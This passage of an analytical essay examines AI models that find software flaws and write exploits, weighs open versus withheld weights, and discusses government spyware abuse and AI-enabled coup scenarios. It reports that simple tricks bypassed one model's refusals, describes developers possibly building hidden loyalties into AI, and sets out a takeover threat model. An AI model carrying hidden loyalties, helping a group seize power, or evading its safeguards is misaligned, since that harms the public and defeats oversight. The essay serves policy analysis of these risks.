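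The case against is mostly about speed. Krishnan writes that an attacker can move as fast as they can prompt a model, while a defender has to get through procurement, testing and regulators. Lee's exploits support this point, because they were ready before users could get the update, so even a user who installed updates immediately would have been exposed. Krishnan's other point, that an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all, is weaker. It overstates the problem because a defender can still catch the intruder at a later step.

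Safeguards also matter. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's refusals 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

On this evidence, publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would probably have helped attackers sooner than defenders. The case for withholding a model weakens as it ages. Once a free model can do the same work, refusing a small security firm access to the closed one mainly hurts the firm.

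### When America withholds and China publishes

By December 2026, American developers and their approved users had the newest models with few restrictions, while the public had versions that refused most offensive work. But anyone, including criminals and the governments of sanctioned states, could download a model roughly as good as Mythos 5 that refused nothing.

Chinese companies don't release everything they build. Moonshot has an unreleased version of K3.1 Pro that solved 90.5 percent of its tasks, and other labs may also have stronger models they haven't released. It isn't publicly known whether Chinese agencies have asked for these models, but they would be obvious customers. China can then have the same two layers as the United States, with a better model for insiders and a weaker one for everybody else, except that no company monitors how people use China's weaker model.

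Open weights also help some users more than others. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than an ordinary computer can run. An intelligence agency can buy its own machines to run the model, but an amateur has to rent a hosted copy, and the host may be able to see the requests.

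## Could the holders use it against their own society?

Governments have already turned hacking tools on their own citizens. Companies sell them commercial spyware for breaking into phones, officially to catch terrorists and serious criminals, but researchers keep finding it on the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians. With an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits, an agency could build such tools itself. A less likely but worse possibility is that a small group with exclusive use of the model seizes power.

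### Pegasus and its successors

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can read what is on a phone and turn the phone into a recording device. Poland's justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament in 2024 that Polish agencies had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many of them may have been genuine suspects, but one was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Brejza's phone 33 times that year.

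NSO has several competitors, including Paragon Solutions. In 2025 WhatsApp found that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had targeted more than 90 WhatsApp users, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). Researchers confirmed that Graphite's targets included journalists and activists in Italy. Graphite can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. Britain's NCSC estimates that about 100 countries have access to spyware or similar tools.

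American agencies have been customers too. The FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration paused the contract, the Trump administration revived it in August 2025, and ICE closed it in January 2026. In April, ICE's acting director told members of Congress that he had approved investigators' use of spyware, but he did not name the product. The department says ICE has "no relationship" with Paragon, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). As of May, the public did not know how widely ICE used spyware, whether it did so inside the United States, or whether its agents got a warrant first.

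### What has held spyware back

Spyware used to be expensive. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO charged a government $500,000 for setup, $650,000 to spy on ten iPhone users, and $800,000 for another 100 targets. At $8,000 per target, a government could afford to watch a party's leaders, but watching 100,000 of its members would have cost $800 million.

Spyware companies also depend on a limited supply of zero-days. Citizen Lab has several times captured exploits that a company was using and reported them to the software's maker. The patches disarmed the company for a while, according to *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) by Ronald Deibert, who founded and directs Citizen Lab.

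The vendors have been bad at keeping secrets. In 2015 hackers published the internal files of the Italian company Hacking Team, including its emails and its contracts with intelligence units. Citizen Lab has mapped parts of the server networks of seven vendors, which exposed some of their government customers.

The US Commerce Department put the spyware vendor NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that this had significantly damaged the company's finances. A 2023 presidential order barred federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses serious risks to US security or that foreign governments might misuse.

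This pressure has since eased. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the maker of the spyware Predator, and a Greek court convicted one of them two months later over Predator abuses. NSO says American investors have bought it. The blacklist applies only to foreign companies, so American ownership could make NSO's listing redundant, Tech Policy Press suggests. But a US court ordered NSO in 2025 to stop targeting people through WhatsApp. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of breaking that order and said it would ask the court to hold the company in contempt, according to Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026).

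None of this kept spyware from spreading to about 100 countries. It probably did keep most governments to a fairly short list of targets.

### What cheap exploits would change

AI could make exploits much cheaper. The Firefox exploits that Lee built with a free model cost roughly $1,000 each. They used flaws whose fixes were already public, and taking over an up-to-date phone is harder, so a replacement for Pegasus would cost more. But using an exploit on one more phone with the same flaw costs almost nothing. If Citizen Lab got that flaw patched, an agency with a good model might soon find another.

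Sanctions would also matter less, because an agency that writes its own exploits doesn't rely on a spyware vendor that could be blacklisted. The 2023 order probably wouldn't apply either, since it covers only commercial products.

The risk of exposure should be a more durable restraint. Spyware has to send what it collects somewhere, and it leaves traces no matter who wrote it. An agency that spies on more people also gives researchers more phones to examine, and AI has not yet proved good at avoiding detection. However, researchers have learned a lot from tools that companies sold to many governments, because a single discovery could expose several customers. An agency that used its own exploits, perhaps a different one for each target, would be harder to trace and would have no vendor to leak its contracts.

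Phone makers can use the same models to fix flaws. People whose old phones no longer get updates would benefit least and be the easiest to spy on.

A government also has to read what its spyware collects. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a population of about 16 million. A model can sort and summarize stolen messages far more cheaply than human staff can. So even if phones become harder to break into, a government could use much more of what it steals.

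### The argument about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run ministries, and these people can refuse. If AI systems can do this work, a leader needs less cooperation from other people.

Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who replace people with AI systems loyal only to them, and about developers who build in a hidden loyalty. They also worry that a few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Hacking would matter most once armed forces rely heavily on autonomous weapons. A group with a much better model than the defenders have could disable some of these weapons and take control of others during a political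 crisis. It wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with small forces when the rest of the military stood aside.

This scenario needs several things to be true at once:

- The group has a model that the defenders lack, and nobody has already used a similar one to fix the military's systems.
- Much of the country's military force depends on systems that an intruder can control remotely.
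- The group can get into those systems in advance and stay hidden until it acts.
- Its attacks work on enough of them at the same time.
- The people around the group either help it or don't notice.
- Its control lasts until other soldiers and officials give in.

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some writers on AI governance argued that such a plot had become more plausible because a group that once had to recruit many expert hackers might now need only a few people with access to the model. They also considered less ambitious plots, in which a group disrupts specific targets at a decisive moment rather than seizing the army's weapons.

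The number of people matters partly because each of them might talk. If each of n plotters has an independent chance p of giving the plot away, the chance that it stays secret is:

(1 − p)^n

If each person in a plot independently had a 5 percent chance of exposing it, a plot of 50 people would have an 8 percent chance of staying secret, and a plot of five would have a 77 percent chance. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a smaller group might be easier to stop once discovered. Still, the example supports the claim that replacing people with AI would remove an important safeguard.

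### Why hacking may not be enough

Armed forces use many different systems, some of which have no internet connection. Suppose the plotters have to disable 20 of them and have a 90 percent chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 12 percent. The plotters' odds would be much better if the systems shared a component with the same flaw, as the many Windows machines vulnerable to EternalBlue did. Militaries can reduce this danger by buying from several suppliers, though that makes their equipment more expensive to maintain.

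The plotters would also have to stay hidden inside military networks, perhaps for months, and there is less evidence that AI helps with long-term persistence than with any other ability. A single discovery could lead investigators to the whole plot.

Plotters who successfully attacked the networks would still need loyal people. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB. They cut the phones at Gorbachev's holiday villa and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

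Hacking might also help a group win over soldiers who have no loyalty to it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so plotters hurry to make their victory look certain. In the past they often did this by taking over the radio station. Hackers might do it by silencing the government's channels and sending convincing false orders. But soldiers who know the network has been hacked may stop believing any orders they receive.

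A president who wants to stay in power illegally needs any of this less, because the armed forces already take the president's orders. Spying on judges, generals and opponents would be more useful to such a leader, and governments have long experience with it. No coup is known to have depended on hacking, and the plot that Davidson and colleagues describe requires armed forces far more automated than today's. Domestic spying is therefore the more likely danger, though a coup would do more harm.

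### Who can check the user?

| Restraint | Who can check it | What can happen if the overseer is the user |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance law | Judges and government lawyers | The agency never asks for a warrant, and the target never learns of the spying |
| Inspectors and legislatures | Inspectors general and congressional committees | The president dismisses the inspectors, and the president's party declines to investigate |
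| Contract terms | The developer, if it can see how the customer uses the model | The agency runs the model where the developer can't look |
| Logs | Whoever holds a complete copy | The agency deletes them or keeps them classified |
| Refusal by the model | Testers who have the same version | The agency asks for a version that refuses less, or retrains the model if it has the weights |

In the United States, the Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching a phone. Foreign intelligence has looser rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including messages to and from Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches of foreign intelligence data by the FBI. Some were for racial-justice protesters and donors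 to a congressional candidate. Reviewers could find the searches because the FBI's systems had recorded them in a log that people other than the searcher could read.

Inspectors and legislators can do little if the executive refuses to cooperate. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Members of Congress asked about ICE's spyware in the fall of 2025 and got an answer the following April that did not name the tool. Senator Ron Wyden's staff spent weeks trying to arrange a briefing with Paragon's American owner, which stopped replying.

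Greece is an example of oversight that was not independent enough of the people using the surveillance tools. In 2019 the prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, put the national intelligence service under his own office. In 2021 the service tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, who was about to lead the socialist party, and somebody tried to infect his phone with the spyware Predator. Mitsotakis called the wiretap legal but politically unacceptable, and the government denied using Predator. Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament, learned of the attempted infection from the Parliament's technicians, not from any Greek authority.

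### What a contract can do

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans was part of its dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported in May 2026 that a contract then nearing completion would bar the NSA from using the company's model to process Americans' data. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had approved the arrangement.

If the final contract kept that clause, the clause would be broader than a ban on mass surveillance, because it would also protect a single senator or journalist. But it would be hard to apply. An analyst looking for flaws in a foreign phone network might come across Americans' calls, and the same phones are on sale in Tehran and Chicago. The AI model could build an exploit without accessing anyone's data, and the agency could then use the exploit on an American without the model's help.

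Anthropic would also have trouble checking for violations. The report says the model was for the NSA's classified networks, which an outside company can't normally monitor. The half dozen Anthropic engineers who reportedly work inside the agency might notice one, but The Decoder writes that it isn't clear whether they take part in active operations. Secrecy rules would limit what they could report to the company, let alone to the public.

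OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract after public criticism. Under the new wording, the department may not intentionally use OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans at home, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). The amended contract also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that picks up Americans while targeting foreigners, which is the main complaint about Section 702. Excluding whole agencies is a cruder rule, but it is easier for a company to check because the company only needs to know who the customer is.

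A developer that finds a violation can cut off the customer if the developer still controls the servers, but it would then have to expect a fight with the government. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing contract language, and in June parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of a White House order, as Defense One reported. The government has shown that it can take these models away from the developer's customers, so it could also threaten to.

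Model refusals are an even weaker restraint on an agency. A request to break into a phone looks the same whether the owner is a foreign spy or a senator, and agencies' lawful work requires versions that refuse less. Developers' published tests mostly measure how often outsiders can get forbidden help, so they provide little evidence of what a model does when a legitimate customer breaks the law.

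AI developers also hold these capabilities, and their staff have new models weeks before anyone else. OpenAI's internal monitoring might catch one employee who used Astra to hack a politician, but it would offer less protection against the executives who control the monitoring, unless engineers refused to cooperate or told outsiders.

### Private companies with permission to attack

Deibert warned in April 2026 that the Trump administration might let private companies carry out offensive cyber operations for the government. Military commanders must notify Congress of such operations, but a contractor's chief executive does not have to. Congress might have to subpoena the company, which could then claim the details were trade secrets. Deibert also expected contractors to hoard zero-days outside the vulnerabilities equities process, and thought spyware companies would be well placed to win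 the work because they already have the skills.

He gives the example of Dark Matter, a company in the United Arab Emirates that employed former NSA and CIA contractors and reportedly targeted American citizens and officials. Three of the people involved later admitted to providing unlicensed services to a foreign government, in agreements that let them avoid prosecution.

Four months later, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) created a program of this kind, though a narrower one than Deibert feared. Vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the program and must approve every operation in writing. They can't approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use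 of force under international law. The departments can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The memorandum gives Americans some protection. A company that hits an American's computer by mistake must stop, limit what it keeps and notify the government. But the memorandum also provides for operations aimed at Americans, after a Justice Department review and any court approval the law requires. The directors send their annual report to two White House officials, and the public text doesn't require them to send one to Congress. The public text also doesn't mention the equities process, though a classified annex may cover it.

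Companies in the program may also sign commercial agreements with other businesses and with state or local agencies, and can use information from these partners to propose operations. A company could therefore profit from finding more people to hack. The written approvals should limit this if the directors have the time and independence to reject proposals.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the private-sector hacking program would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* found that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". In mid-October the administration was preparing to appoint the program's leaders but had not settled how to pay companies or protect them legally (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US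 moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

AI could make the program much larger, because a small company with a good model could propose and run many operations. OpenAI and Anthropic normally require the target's consent for penetration testing, so a contractor targeting a criminal gang would need special terms from the developer. It could instead use an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but then no developer could see what it was doing.

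### Sharing access and auditing use

Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups, rather than just one, to have the capabilities that could help someone seize power. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and train them not to help with coups. They think governments should buy military AI from several companies and keep any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup.

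Some critics of withholding argue for general release. They think an exclusive model gives ambitious people a reason to pressure or infiltrate its developer, and that releasing it to everyone would remove that reason. They may be right about coups, but publishing Mythos Preview in April would also have given it to criminals before most defenders could patch their systems.

A developer could give early access to its models to people who help check the government's power, such as the legislature's auditors, the courts' security staff, opposition parties and groups like Citizen Lab. They could search their own phones and software for flaws that an agency might use against them, and this would cost the developer very little. They would have to guard their access well, because they are often targets of hacking.

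Independent auditors need records that the agency being audited can't secretly change. Anthropic uses hashes for this purpose with the flaws it finds, and an agency could do the same by sending a hash of each day's operation log to a court or a legislative committee. An altered log would no longer match its hash. An agency could still leave an operation out of the log, so auditors would need a second record to compare it with, such as the developer's count of how much the agency had used the model. That count could show, for example, that half of the work was missing from the log, without revealing any targets.

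Deibert wants democratic governments to jointly outlaw mercenary hacking, and technology companies to oppose private attacks on computer networks. He also calls for much more money for independent watchdogs. Citizen Lab would presumably benefit from that money, but its record supports his proposal. Citizen Lab, WhatsApp and the European Parliament's technicians uncovered several of the abuses described here without needing permission from the governments they were investigating.
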